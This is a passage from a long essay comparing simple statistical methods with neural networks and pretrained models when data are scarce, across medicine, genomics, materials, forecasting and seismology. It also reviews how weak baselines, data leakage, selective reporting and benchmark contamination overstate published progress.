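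The rule is rough, and *Adequate sample size for developing prediction models is not simply related to events per variable* (2016) disputes it in its title, but many studies miss even this modest target. Only four of the 25 studies covered by *Systematic review of prognostic models in Parkinson's disease* (2025) clearly met it, and five had fewer than 100 patients. The studies in *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes* (2026), a review of diabetes after pregnancy, had 75 to 3,203 patients and 10 to 608 events.

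Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, measured how many events different methods need. They copied each of three groups of real patients with cancer or head injuries 6 to 20 times to make populations of 17,000 to 26,000. They fitted five kinds of model to each population and used each fitted model to generate new outcomes, so every method had one test in which the true relationship had the form it assumes. They then trained all five methods on samples of increasing size.

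Van der Ploeg and colleagues' main measure was "optimism", the amount by which a model's AUC on its own training patients exceeds its AUC on other patients. Logistic regression generally needed 20 to 50 events per variable to bring optimism below 0.01. Neural networks and random forests often remained above that level with more than 200 events per variable. The researchers concluded that modern methods may need over ten times as many events, and that medical researchers should use them only with very large datasets. In their brain injury group, 22 percent of patients died within six months and there were ten predictors, so 20 events per variable would require about 900 patients, and 200 would require about 9,000.

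However, optimism is a questionable measure of whether a method is worth using. A random forest fits its training patients almost perfectly, so its optimism is necessarily high, yet in this study the forests predicted new patients about as well as logistic regression did. The results for the largest brain injury sample, 8,655 patients, are more useful. When a logistic regression had generated the outcomes, the network scored 0.800 on new patients and the regression 0.806. When a network had generated them, the network scored 0.802 and the regression 0.762. With that many patients, using a network lowered the score slightly when the underlying relationship was simple and raised it by more when it was not. The researchers ran the methods mostly with default settings, and the dispute over 80 handwritten digits showed how much such settings can worsen a network's results.

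### Logistic regression and machine learning in medicine

In 2019 Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning, including trees and support vector machines as well as neural networks. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that machine learning had no advantage in AUC across the review's 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias. Machine learning did have an advantage in the comparisons with a high risk of bias, according to *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction after percutaneous coronary intervention*. At least some of its apparent superiority in medicine therefore probably came from flawed studies.

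The review compared only AUC, and 79 percent of the studies did not report whether predicted risks matched actual ones. More than half did not clearly explain how they tuned their models, so some of the machine learning may have been done poorly.

Flexible methods can also perform unpredictably even when their average is close to that of regression. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (2025), a review of models for stroke patients, reports a mean AUC of 0.83 for regression models and 0.81 for machine learning models. The regression scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.87, while the machine learning scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.98. Some of that wider range may reflect real differences in performance, but small samples can also produce very high or very low scores by luck.

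Hu and colleagues say clinical tables favour regression because they usually have few patients, noisy measurements, and a small set of predictors that doctors already know to matter and that have roughly straight-line effects. A reader's comment under *Neural nets vs. regression models*, a 2019 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, illustrates why noise matters. If the true relationship is a curve but the points scatter around it by more than the curve bends, a straight line will predict about as well as a network.

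More data does not always change this. Another reader pointed to a well-known Google study that used neural networks to predict deaths and other outcomes from the electronic records of over 200,000 hospital patients. The study's supplement shows that logistic regressions came within 0.01 or 0.02 of the networks' AUC.

### Pretrained models on biomedical tables

The older comparisons used methods trained from scratch. Pretrained models for tabular data beat boosted trees by the most on small samples of loans, so they should also suit small patient datasets.

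*TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on 94 public biomedical datasets, ranging from hospital records to measurements of proteins and genes. The main comparison used the 21 methods that could handle every type of task. The five best methods included at least one pretrained model on 88 datasets, at least one tree-based method on 57, at least one network trained from scratch on 48, and at least one older method, such as penalised regression, on 41.

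The ten methods with the best average ranks performed similarly, and none was significantly better than another. They were five pretrained models, two networks trained from scratch and three tree-based methods. The table shows typical scores on a scale where the worst method on each dataset gets 0 and the best gets 1.

| Method | Median score | Time to predict 1,000 rows (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
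| TabICLv2 (pretrained) | 0.929 | 24.2 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.918 | 0.05 |
| TabM (network trained from scratch) | 0.914 | 0.4 |
| Ridge regression (penalises large weights) | 0.880 | 0.003 |
| Linear model with no penalty | 0.658 | 0.006 |

By far the largest gain came from adding a penalty to a linear model, which takes very little extra work. The scale is relative, so it does not show how many more patients a hospital would classify correctly with each method. Older methods did relatively better on tables with many columns per row, and networks trained from scratch did better with more rows. Some of the researchers had helped develop iLTM, one of the pretrained models, but it ranked only seventh.

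The strongest test with very few records is TabBench-Bio, which Jules Kreuer and colleagues introduced in September 2026. It has 46 biomedical datasets with up to 10,000 columns, and each model can learn from at most 100 rows. Neuralk-AI, whose own model came third, reports that Kumo-Tabular was first in November with an Elo rating of 1,240, against 1,000 for a random forest with standard settings, which implies that it beat the forest in about 80 percent of comparisons. On TabArena, where tables are mostly larger, the leading pretrained models led the same forest by more than 900 points. With 100 rows, chance decides more of the comparisons, and a model's prior assumptions cannot fully make up for that. Still, pretrained networks led on the kind of data for which van der Ploeg and colleagues had advised against using networks at all.

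### Predicting the effects of gene changes

Biologists can switch a gene off, or make it more active, and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. They cannot afford to test every gene, let alone every pair, so they want to predict the results. One experiment may measure 100,000 cells, but all the cells with the same altered gene give information about one change, so the number of records that matters is the number of different changes, often a few hundred.

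Several groups have pretrained networks on millions of cells to predict the effects of altering genes, among other purposes. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five such models and two other deep networks with very simple methods. In one test, the networks were trained on experiments that altered 100 single genes and 62 pairs, then predicted the results for 62 other pairs. The baseline added the two single-gene effects. If altering gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 1.0 on a logarithmic scale, and altering gene B raises it by 0.5, the baseline predicts a rise of 1.5 for altering both. Every network had a substantially larger error than this baseline, which used no data from pairs.

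Adding up the separate effects of two changes cannot predict interactions, where the combined effect differs from that sum, so interactions were the networks' best chance to improve on addition. But none of the networks was better at finding interactions than a baseline that assumed nothing would change.

For single genes that were absent from training, the researchers used a small linear model:

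expression = G × W × Pᵀ + b

In the linear model, G holds ten numbers for each measured gene, P holds ten numbers for each altered gene, and b is the average result of the training experiments. The model has to learn only the 100 weights in W. No network consistently beat this model, or even b alone. Only the same linear model with P taken from experiments on a different type of cell consistently beat all the other methods. Pretraining therefore helped when the earlier data came from the same kind of experiment, but pretraining on millions of unaltered cells helped very little.

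The team had asked the networks' developers to check its code, so it probably didn't grossly misuse them. But the team used only four datasets, all from cancer cells. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also found that a simple baseline beat the best networks.

#### The replies

One reply is that the scoring is at fault. Most genes barely react to any given change, so a forecast of "no reaction" or "the average reaction" can have a small total error while missing everything of interest. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, found correlations above 0.95 between predicted and actual gene activity on most datasets, with little difference between methods. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative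 Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (2025) tested whether each of 13 measures could distinguish a very good forecast from an uninformative one, using 14 datasets. On the measures that could, deep networks beat the average and the linear model, and sometimes the sum of single effects.

Another reply concerns the amount of data. *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction* (Cole, Huizing and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 600 models. It also found no clear benefit from pretrained models on the dataset of gene pairs. On a larger dataset, with about 2,000 altered genes in each of four cell types, some pretrained descriptions of genes were much better than others. In one cell type, the best closed 77 percent of the gap between the average forecast and the estimated limit set by experimental error.

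The best descriptions came from networks trained on known interactions between proteins, and from texts about what genes do. Models pretrained on cells, including those of the researchers' own company, GenBio AI, did worse. The final prediction step simply averaged the measured effects of the genes most similar to the new one. More elaborate methods did no better, and further training of the pretrained networks sometimes made them worse because there were too few experiments.

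In *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a different method. They compared eight methods on six datasets with 86 to 2,393 altered genes. A random forest did best overall, ahead of the neural networks and the linear model, when its inputs came from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions compiled by biologists.

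They also found that rankings can depend on how the scoring software handles predictions. Many models predict one result per altered gene, and the software copies it to match the number of measured cells. With 100 copies and 100 untreated cells, copying alone multiplies a standard test statistic by about 7.6 without adding information, so tiny predicted effects count as significant. On one measure, the top-ranked model changed in 87 percent of evaluations when the researchers scored up to 4,000 genes instead of 50.

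Pretraining on a huge number of cells did not by itself produce good predictions, as the sceptics said. But networks can supply useful descriptions of genes, so the sceptics' broader suggestion that deep learning adds nothing here looks too strong. The best use of a network may be to provide the inputs for a simple method, as with Buckmann and Hill's text classifiers. Predictions for new cell types remain poor, and Li and colleagues found no method that made them consistently well.

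### Molecules and materials

Dataset size has a clearer effect in materials science. In 2020 Alexander Dunn and colleagues published Matbench, a set of 13 tasks such as predicting a steel's strength or whether a compound conducts electricity. The tasks range in size from 312 to 132,752 materials. They compared conventional methods, which start from properties that chemists know how to calculate, with graph networks, which start from the arrangement of the atoms. A graph network gives each atom a list of numbers and repeatedly updates it using the lists of neighbouring atoms.

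Graph networks tended to do better than conventional methods with about 10,000 materials or more, and worse with fewer. A graph network has to learn from examples much of the information that the calculated properties already contain. The threshold does not apply to all neural networks. In 2021 Pierre-Paul De Breuck and colleagues tested MODNet, a neural network that uses a selection of the calculated properties. It outperformed the previous leaders on six of the 13 tasks and did particularly well with fewer than 10,000 materials.

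Many chemists have little data. Kevin Jablonka and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3 on questions and answers in plain language, such as whether an alloy of a given composition forms a single phase. With about 50 examples, it matched a specialised model trained on more than 1,000. Across a range of tasks, it often equalled or beat conventional methods when data were scarce, though these tended to catch up as data grew. A 2025 study by Joren Van Herck and colleagues repeated the approach with three smaller open models, which beat conventional methods on most simple classification tasks. Sorting materials into two classes is easier than predicting an exact value, so these results are less impressive than they may sound. Still, fine-tuning saves a small laboratory the work of designing inputs for each new problem.

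### Forecasting a short series

The shop's 104 weeks contain less information than 104 separate records would, because sales in one week resemble those in the week before. If the correlation between neighbouring weeks is r, and it fades steadily over longer gaps, n weeks tell the shop about as much about its average sales as this number of independent weeks:

n × (1 − r) / (1 + r)

With a correlation of 0.8, the 104 weeks provide about as much information as 12 independent weeks. The records also cover each season only twice. If the second summer was better than the first, no method can determine from these records alone whether the shop is growing or the weather was good.

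Classical forecasting methods have very few adjustable numbers. Simple exponential smoothing, for example, moves the last forecast part of the way towards the latest result. If a shop forecast sales of 400 tubs and sold 450, and the method moves 30 percent of the way, the next forecast is 415. That percentage is the main number that has to be estimated from the data. Other versions add a trend and a seasonal pattern.

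In a 2018 paper, Spyros Makridakis, who has run forecasting competitions since the 1980s, and two colleagues compared classical forecasting methods with machine learning. According to a passage quoted under Gelman's post, they began after reading a claim that a neural network could forecast share prices with remarkable accuracy. They asked for the information needed to repeat the work but never received it. In their own test on 1,045 monthly series, the classical methods were more accurate than machine learning at every forecasting horizon.

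Each of those networks learned from one series at a time, whereas the winning models in Makridakis's fourth and fifth competitions learned from many. The fourth, in 2018, had 100,000 series. The six entries that used only machine learning all did worse than a simple average of classical forecasts. But the winner, which combined exponential smoothing with a neural network trained across many series, was nearly 10 percent more accurate than that average. The fifth, in 2020, used 42,840 related series of Walmart's sales. The winner used boosted trees trained on many products and shops together, and beat the best classical benchmark by about 22 percent. Only 7.5 percent of the teams beat that benchmark.

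A shop that has only its own records can use a forecasting model pretrained on many other time series. In 2024 Abdul Fatir Ansari and colleagues at Amazon introduced Chronos, which treats a series much as a language model treats text. It rescales the series, rounds each value to one of about 4,000 levels and learns to predict the next level. On 27 datasets not used in its training, it was more accurate than classical methods fitted to each series, and about as accurate as networks trained on those datasets.

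The forecasting company Nixtla, which sells a rival model, disputed the significance of this result. On more than 50,000 mostly short series from the competitions and from tourism, it found that an average of four classical methods was about 10 percent more accurate than the largest Chronos model and several times faster. Chronos's test used different data, including many long series of hourly or daily values. These contain more patterns to recognise, while yearly and quarterly figures give a complex model little to learn from.

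Pretrained models have improved since. In October 2025 Amazon reported that Chronos-2, which can also use information such as planned promotions, had the best results on three large benchmarks, two of them built by its own researchers. Many test series are public, so it is hard to be sure that such a model was not trained on them. A 2025 study by Shi Bin Hoo and colleagues avoided this problem by using TabPFN, which was trained only on artificial tables. Given columns for the date and season, TabPFN matched the largest original Chronos model with about one sixty-fifth of the parameters. A pretrained model is now worth trying for the shop, but the shop should also compute the average of a few classical forecasts and look up the figure for the same week last year.

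The table gives the best-supported choice in each field.

| Field | Number of records | Best-supported method | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient outcomes, methods trained from scratch | Often a few hundred to a few thousand patients | Logistic regression, which does as well as machine learning | Christodoulou and colleagues, reported by Hu and colleagues |
| Biomedical tables of many sizes | Up to 226,342 rows | Pretrained table models, without a significant lead over the best trees | Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues |
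| Biomedical tables with very few rows | At most 100 training rows | Pretrained table models | TabBench-Bio, reported by Neuralk-AI |
| Effects of changing two genes | 162 training experiments | Adding the single effects, though this depends on the measure | Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues |
| Effects of changing an untested gene | 86 to 2,393 altered genes | Random forest with known gene functions | Panagopoulos and colleagues |
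| Properties of materials | Below about 10,000 | Methods using calculated properties, including some networks | Dunn and colleagues; De Breuck and colleagues |
| Properties of materials | Above about 10,000 | Graph networks | Dunn and colleagues |
| Sorting molecules and materials into classes | From about 50 | Fine-tuned language models, often level with conventional methods | Jablonka and colleagues |
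| Short yearly, quarterly or monthly series | Tens to a few hundred values | Average of classical forecasts, with newer pretrained models as rivals | Nixtla |
| Series of many kinds and lengths | None needed for training beyond the series itself | Pretrained forecasting models | Ansari and colleagues |

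## How published comparisons overstate progress

In medicine, part of machine learning's apparent lead over logistic regression probably came from flawed studies, and papers in other fields can mislead in similar ways. Researchers may compare a new method with a poor version of the old one, let information about the test answers leak into the training, or publish only the best of many attempts. A language model's training text may also contain the test questions. Gains from these faults disappear when somebody uses the method on new cases.

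### Weak baselines

How good a new method looks depends as much on the baseline as on the method. Suppose a neural network's forecasts of a shop's weekly sales are off by 40 tubs on average. That is 43 percent less error than repeating last week's figure, which misses by 70, but only 5 percent less than a carefully prepared regression, which misses by 42.

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, looked for weak baselines in research on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products to customers. They collected 18 papers that proposed deep learning methods at four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018, and could reproduce only seven with the developers' code and data. They compared these seven with much simpler methods, such as recommending to each customer what the customers with the most similar past choices chose. The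 researchers tried 35 settings for each simple method and kept the best, while for the networks they used the settings that the developers had reported as best.

The simple methods often beat six of the seven networks. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. On data from the review site Epinions, one of the six networks put the product a customer had chosen among its top five suggestions 42 percent of the time. Recommending the most popular products to everyone did so 54 percent of the time. The network's developers had not included that baseline or explained how they tuned the ones they did include.

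A larger audit by the same group, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), covered 26 papers and reproduced 12. Simpler methods beat 11 of the 12 reproduced methods, and the other was clearly better on only one dataset. A lack of data does not explain these results, since even the Epinions dataset, which the researchers call comparatively small, contains about 660,000 observations. The audits suggest that weak baselines can spread through a field. If the first networks beat only untuned methods, and developers compare later networks only with earlier ones, a series of papers can report progress even if none of the networks beats a good simple method.

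In physics, the most common fault is to compare the speeds of a neural network and a standard program at different levels of accuracy. Physicists simulate fluids by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure vary in space and time. Standard programs compute the solution on a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Suppose a standard program takes 100 seconds on a fine grid, while a network takes one second but has a 2 percent error. The network is 100 times faster in that comparison, but if the standard program can reach the same 2 percent error in half a second on a coarser grid, the network is slower at equal accuracy.

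McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 76 papers claiming that machine learning beat a standard method at solving equations related to fluids. In 60 of them, or 79 percent, the comparison was unfair, either because the accuracy or running time did not match or because the standard method was slow for that problem. Another two were doubtful, and 14 seemed fair. McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger standard method, which was at least 100 times faster than the original one in nine cases and beat the machine learning method in seven.

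These ten tests mostly covered highly cited papers on fairly simple equations, so the results may not apply to harder problems. McGreivy reports in *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* that Johannes Brandstetter, who co-founded a company that sells AI-driven simulations, made roughly this objection and expected better results in complex industrial applications. McGreivy also reports that Stephan Hoyer, who leads a team at Google Research, had independently reached conclusions similar to the audit's and moved on to weather and climate. Brandstetter may turn out to be right about harder problems, but that would not justify the comparisons that researchers had already published.

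### The aftershock network

A 2018 paper in *Nature* shows how a weak baseline can make a simple pattern look like a success for deep learning. In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, DeVries, Viégas and colleagues wanted to predict where aftershocks would strike. They divided the ground around each large earthquake into cells 5 kilometres across and labelled each cell by whether an aftershock occurred there within a year. They also calculated six numbers describing how the earthquake had changed the stress in the rock at the centre of each cell. The network received the size of each number and the negative of that size, 12 inputs in all, and returned the probability of an aftershock in that cell.

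The network took 12 inputs and had six layers of 50 units. It had 13,451 adjustable weights and constants, with 650 in the first layer, 2,550 in each of the other five, and 51 in the output unit. The researchers trained it on about three quarters of the earthquakes, with more than 131,000 aftershocks, and tested it on the rest.

The network had an AUC of 0.849 on the test earthquakes. The baseline was the change in Coulomb failure stress, a standard measure of whether an earthquake has brought nearby faults closer to slipping, and it scored 0.583, not much better than guessing. *Nature* reported in a news headline that artificial intelligence "nails predictions of earthquake aftershocks". But only 6 percent of the cells where the network predicted an aftershock had one, against 3 percent for the baseline.

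Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, replaced the whole network with a logistic regression on a single input:

P(aftershock) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀ x))

Here x is the sum of the sizes of the six stress changes, and β₀ and β₁ are the only two adjustable numbers. One unit of a neural network performs the same calculation. This two-parameter model had an AUC of 0.85, the same as the network, and the same share of its positive predictions were correct.

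Mignan and Broccardo then dropped the stress calculations, which depend on uncertain assumptions about the rock, and used two more direct inputs. These were the distance r from the cell to the fault rupture and the average distance d that the fault slipped, both in metres:

P(aftershock) = 1 / (1 + e^−(10.18 − 2.32 × log₁₀ r + 1.16 × log₁₀ d))

*One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*, a reply published in *Nature* in October 2019, includes a version of the formula with three adjustable numbers. It scored 0.86, slightly more than the network. For an earthquake with an average slip of one metre, it gives 0.71 for a cell 10 kilometres from the rupture and 0.33 for one 50 kilometres away. These values are useful for ranking cells but are far too high as real probabilities, because the training data contained as many cells with aftershocks as without.

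The 2018 paper already contained the evidence against the baseline. One of its figures gives an AUC of about 0.847 for each of two simple stress measures, but the abstract gives only the Coulomb score for comparison. According to Mignan and Broccardo, some of the same researchers had reported AUCs of about 0.85 for such measures in 2017.

Brendan Meade, one of the network's developers, replied that the close match with a simpler model was "a core result of our paper" (quoted in Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals*, 2019). His reply is partly fair, because the 2018 paper does report that each of three simple measures explains more than 98 percent of the variation in the network's forecast for an idealised earthquake. This finding supports the paper as a study of what triggers aftershocks, but it doesn't support the suggestion that deep learning had improved the forecasts.

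Another critic, Shah (2019), argued in *Stand Up for Best Practices* that the paper also suffered from data leakage. The network had scored much higher on the test earthquakes than on those it had learned from, the reverse of what one would expect. *Nature* declined to correct the paper, on the grounds that the researchers were mainly interested in insight into the natural world rather than in algorithm design. Shah's charge is harder to establish than the one about the baseline, because DeVries and colleagues had kept each earthquake entirely in either the training or the test data, and the test earthquakes may have been easier to predict.

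More examples would not have put the network ahead of the regression. Mignan (2019), in *Forecasting aftershocks*, explains that treating each cell as a separate example had turned the maps into an ordinary table with 12 columns and a label. Aftershocks become less common with distance in a simple way, so the lowest error each model could reach was about the same. Mignan still recommends deep learning for satellite images and recordings of seismic waves.

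Seismologists are still finding similar results. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) tested a network that predicts how many earthquakes will occur each week in each square of a map. The network beat a linear model, but its advantage disappeared when the researchers gave the linear model a separate constant for each square to account for how many earthquakes usually occur there.

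### Data leakage

Leakage can reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose the clinic tests two classifiers on 100 messages, but 30 of them are copies of training messages because patients often send the same message twice. A network that has memorised its training messages gets all 30 copies and 49 of the 70 new messages right, for a score of 79 percent. A regression too simple to memorise anything gets 72 percent right on both the copies and the new messages. The clinic would choose the network, even though the regression does better on new messages, by 72 percent to 70.

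*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes eight types of leakage, including duplicates. In one study, a model meant to detect high blood pressure was given data on whether the patient took drugs for it. In another, researchers wanted to predict gene mutations in new patients, but their training and test data contained tissue images from the same patients. A study of autism left out the borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose, so its test was easier than diagnosis in practice.

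Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 reviews in which researchers had found leakage in their own fields, affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. The affected papers include 48 of the 71 clinical prediction papers that Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed; in those 48, researchers had used the test data to choose which variables to include. Leakage also occurs in leading journals. A 2020 oncology paper in *Nature* had more than 600 citations before anyone found the error, according to *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*.

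Kapoor and Narayanan reran studies that predicted civil wars to see how much difference leakage makes. Of the 12 papers they reviewed, four claimed that complex methods were better than logistic regression, and all four had leakage. One had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, so the training data contained traces of the test data. After correction, the complex methods were no longer substantially better than logistic regression. They also did worse than simply predicting war wherever there had been war the year before, according to *What is a claim in ML-oriented research* (2021), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog.

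The COVID-19 pandemic led to a rush of models that diagnosed the disease from chest X-rays and CT scans. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* (2020), a review by Roberts and colleagues published in a journal in 2021, found 2,212 studies from January to early October 2020. Of these, 415 passed an initial screening and 61 passed a quality check. Flawed methods or biased data left none of the models in those 61 studies fit for potential clinical use. Leakage was only one of the problems, and the Princeton University list, which counts 62 studies in the review, records it in 16.

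### Reporting the best of many runs

A developer can also get a high score by testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best result. Suppose 20 versions would each be right 80 percent of the time in the long run, and the developer tests each on the same 100 examples. If their errors are unrelated, the best version will typically score about 87 percent. Real versions share many of their errors, which reduces the effect, but a paper that reports only the best score on the test data will still tend to overstate the model's accuracy. The developer should choose the version on separate validation data and use the test data once, at the end.

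In image retrieval, a network learns to give similar pictures similar lists of numbers, so that a user can search a collection with a photograph. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that most papers in this field measured accuracy on the test pictures at intervals during training and reported the highest figure. Researchers also changed other things along with the method they were testing. One widely cited paper used a newer pretrained network than its competitors. Before any training for the task, that network already scored 48.7 percent on a collection of bird pictures, compared with 41.1 percent for the network its competitors used.

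Many papers claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006, partly because they copied low figures for it from an earlier paper that had implemented it badly. Musgrave and colleagues retested it alongside 13 other methods, nearly all from 2016 to 2019. They used the same network for every method, chose the settings on validation data and averaged ten runs. The table gives the percentage of searches in which the first picture returned was of the right kind.

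| Pictures | Before training for the task | Method from 2006 | Best method from 2016 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 51.1 | 68.1 | 67.7 |
| Cars | 46.9 | 81.8 | 85.5 |
| Products | 50.7 | 73.1 | 76.2 |

The newer methods raised accuracy by at most a few points, while papers had claimed that it doubled. But training a network for the task raised accuracy by 17 to 39 points, so deep learning itself clearly worked. The audit found exaggerated progress from one neural method to the next, and did not address whether networks beat simpler methods. JPT's *Eye-Catching Advances in Some AI Fields Are Not Real* describes a similar finding about pruning, which reduces the computation a network needs by removing connections. Researchers at MIT examined 81 pruning methods and found no clear evidence of improvement over ten years, mainly because developers had rarely compared them properly.

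Companies can also choose which results to publish. In 2025 Shivalika Singh and colleagues examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by visitors' votes, and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions there before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best result gains an advantage over one that submits a single model.

Whole studies also go unpublished when a method fails. Of the 82 papers in McGreivy and Hakim's audit, only four reported that machine learning did worse than the standard method. McGreivy had spent weeks on a popular technique for solving equations with neural networks, which failed on all but the simplest problems, and presented the failure only on a poster at an obscure conference. A friend at another university had also failed with it. McGreivy cites research showing that scientists who use AI receive on average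 three times as many citations, and suspects that many adopt it to help their careers. Hanson similarly complains that fashion leads people to use the new methods where they do not fit. However, the link between AI use and citations does not show why any particular scientist chose AI.

### Test questions in the training data

Language models learn from so much web text that developers can easily include test questions by accident, along with the answers people have posted. A model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. Researchers call this form of leakage contamination. Outsiders can rarely check for it directly because most leading developers do not publish their training data.

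One way to avoid this problem is to write new questions. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand school mathematics problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular public test. Some models were up to 8 percent less accurate on the new problems, and the drop tended to be larger for models that showed more signs of having memorised the old ones, though the leading models did about as well on both sets.

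Researchers can also check whether a model was trained on test material by asking questions it should not be able to answer otherwise. In 2025 Shanchao Liang and colleagues did this with SWE-bench, which tests models on repairing faults in real software projects. They gave models a description of each fault, without the project's files, and asked which file contained it. The highest accuracy was 76 percent on projects in SWE-bench and 53 percent on projects outside it. Some of this difference may arise because the SWE-bench projects are famous, so the training data contains more about them in general. But a model that has learned the layout of those projects in training will repair them more easily than an unfamiliar company's code.

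Contamination is less likely when an organisation tests a model on its own unpublished records. The clinic's messages have never been on the web, so a model can't have learned their correct classes there.

### Gains that survive fair tests

The audits are a good reason to distrust a large lead reported in a single paper. According to McGreivy, all the papers on fluid equations that reported large gains in speed used weak baselines. But the audits do not measure how much AI research as a whole overstates progress. Researchers are more likely to audit a field when they suspect a problem, and Kapoor and Narayanan collected only reviews that found errors. In those reviews, the share of papers with leakage ranged from 18 of 122 in one review of brain imaging to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging, so the rate in one field is a poor guide to the rate in another.

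A method can be good even if the comparison supporting it is faulty. In three of the ten comparisons that McGreivy and Hakim repeated, machine learning still beat the stronger baseline. The 14 papers they considered fair also reported gains, though these tended to be smaller.

Contests offer better evidence because independent organisers choose the data and keep the test answers from the participants. Kapoor and Narayanan give this as a reason why contests avoid much of the leakage found in scientific papers. Makridakis's forecasting competitions worked this way. In the 2018 competition, the winner, which was partly a neural network, achieved a real gain, but every entry that used only machine learning did poorly.

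McGreivy is sceptical about AI in science but accepts that it has made real advances in predicting how proteins fold and in weather forecasting. AI weather forecasts have been up to 20 percent more accurate than conventional ones, though less detailed. AI systems have also proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, so the proofs could not have been in their training text.

Deep learning has also made some progress in earthquake forecasting. Human Progress' *AI predicts how many earthquake aftershocks will strike*, which reprints part of a *Nature* report, describes three later papers whose networks outperformed a leading conventional forecasting model, a much stronger baseline than the Coulomb one used in 2018. The results were preliminary and applied only to limited situations, such as the period after a large earthquake.

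## What organisations with little data gain from AI

A fair test can show that one method predicts better than another, but a firm gains only if the better prediction changes what it does. Hanson claimed that most of the value of prediction lies in small problems, that the method rarely holds a firm back, and that firms use new methods where they do not fit because those methods are fashionable. There is much more evidence now than in 2016 on what firms gain from AI, though most of it concerns general assistants, which his essay did not discuss.

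### What a better forecast is worth

Suppose the shop orders ice cream based on its forecast, and each tub it over-orders or under-orders costs it $2 in spoiled stock or lost sales. A regression that is off by 42 tubs a week costs the shop $84, and a neural network that is off by 40 costs it $80. The network saves about $200 a year, which would pay a specialist for at most a few hours. A chain of 1,000 such shops would save about $200,000 a year with the same model and could afford to have someone build it.

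The soundest part of the pipe comparison is that a method with a high fixed cost pays off only where a lot of money depends on its predictions. But a problem can involve a lot of money and still have few records. A hospital deciding whom to operate on may have only 300 past patients to learn from, while a website may have a billion clicks that are each worth almost nothing. A lower fixed cost also reduces how much money must be at stake. If the shopkeeper can set up a pretrained table model in an afternoon, $200 a year may be enough to justify it.

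What an organisation chooses to predict can matter more than its method or the number of records it has. If a shop's ice cream supplier needs two weeks' notice, even a perfect forecast of next week's sales comes too late to change the order. Overcoming Bias described most firms as having piles of data they barely use and far more they could collect at modest cost. The shop could start by recording what time it runs out of ice cream, which would help it estimate the demand its sales figures miss.

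### The saying that 80 percent of the work is data cleaning

Practitioners often say that 80 percent of the work in a data project is cleaning the data. In a 2019 online discussion, one commenter used the figure to argue that everyone in the field pretends the power lies in clever algorithms. A second commenter asked what the 80 percent measured, and wrote that if it meant hours of work, checking it would require time records from a random sample of organisations. Nobody in the discussion produced such records, and the second commenter considered anecdotes on social media a poor substitute because stories about people secretly doing an AI's work spread more easily.

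The second commenter objected, more convincingly, that even a correct figure would be weak evidence of the method's worth. No amount of cleaning would let a logistic regression find a face in a photograph. A high share of time spent on cleaning could just as well mean that the modelling software has become very easy to use. Suppose a project takes 40 hours of cleaning and 40 of modelling, and a new program cuts the modelling to 10 hours. Cleaning now takes 80 percent of the time instead of 50, although it is no harder than before.

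The hours spent on each kind of work are also a poor guide to how much it improves the result. Suppose 40 hours of cleaning reduce the shop's average error from 54 tubs to 42, and another 10 hours spent on a better method reduce it to 38. Cleaning takes most of the time and brings most of the improvement, but it reduces the error by only 0.3 tubs per hour, compared with 0.4 for work on the method.

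The saying is more useful for planning. If cleaning really takes 80 percent of the hours, a tool that halves the modelling time shortens the project by only a tenth. That supports Hanson's claim about bottlenecks, but it isn't a reason to prefer linear regression, because most methods benefit from clean data.

### What more data is worth

*The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2018) used Amazon's sales forecasts to test whether a retailer with far more records will always forecast better than a small one. It distinguished between having a longer sales history for each product (T periods) and having more products in the same category (N).

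In theory both should help, with diminishing returns. In the version published in 2019, Bajari and colleagues give the rate at which the relative forecast error should shrink:

1/√N + 1/√T

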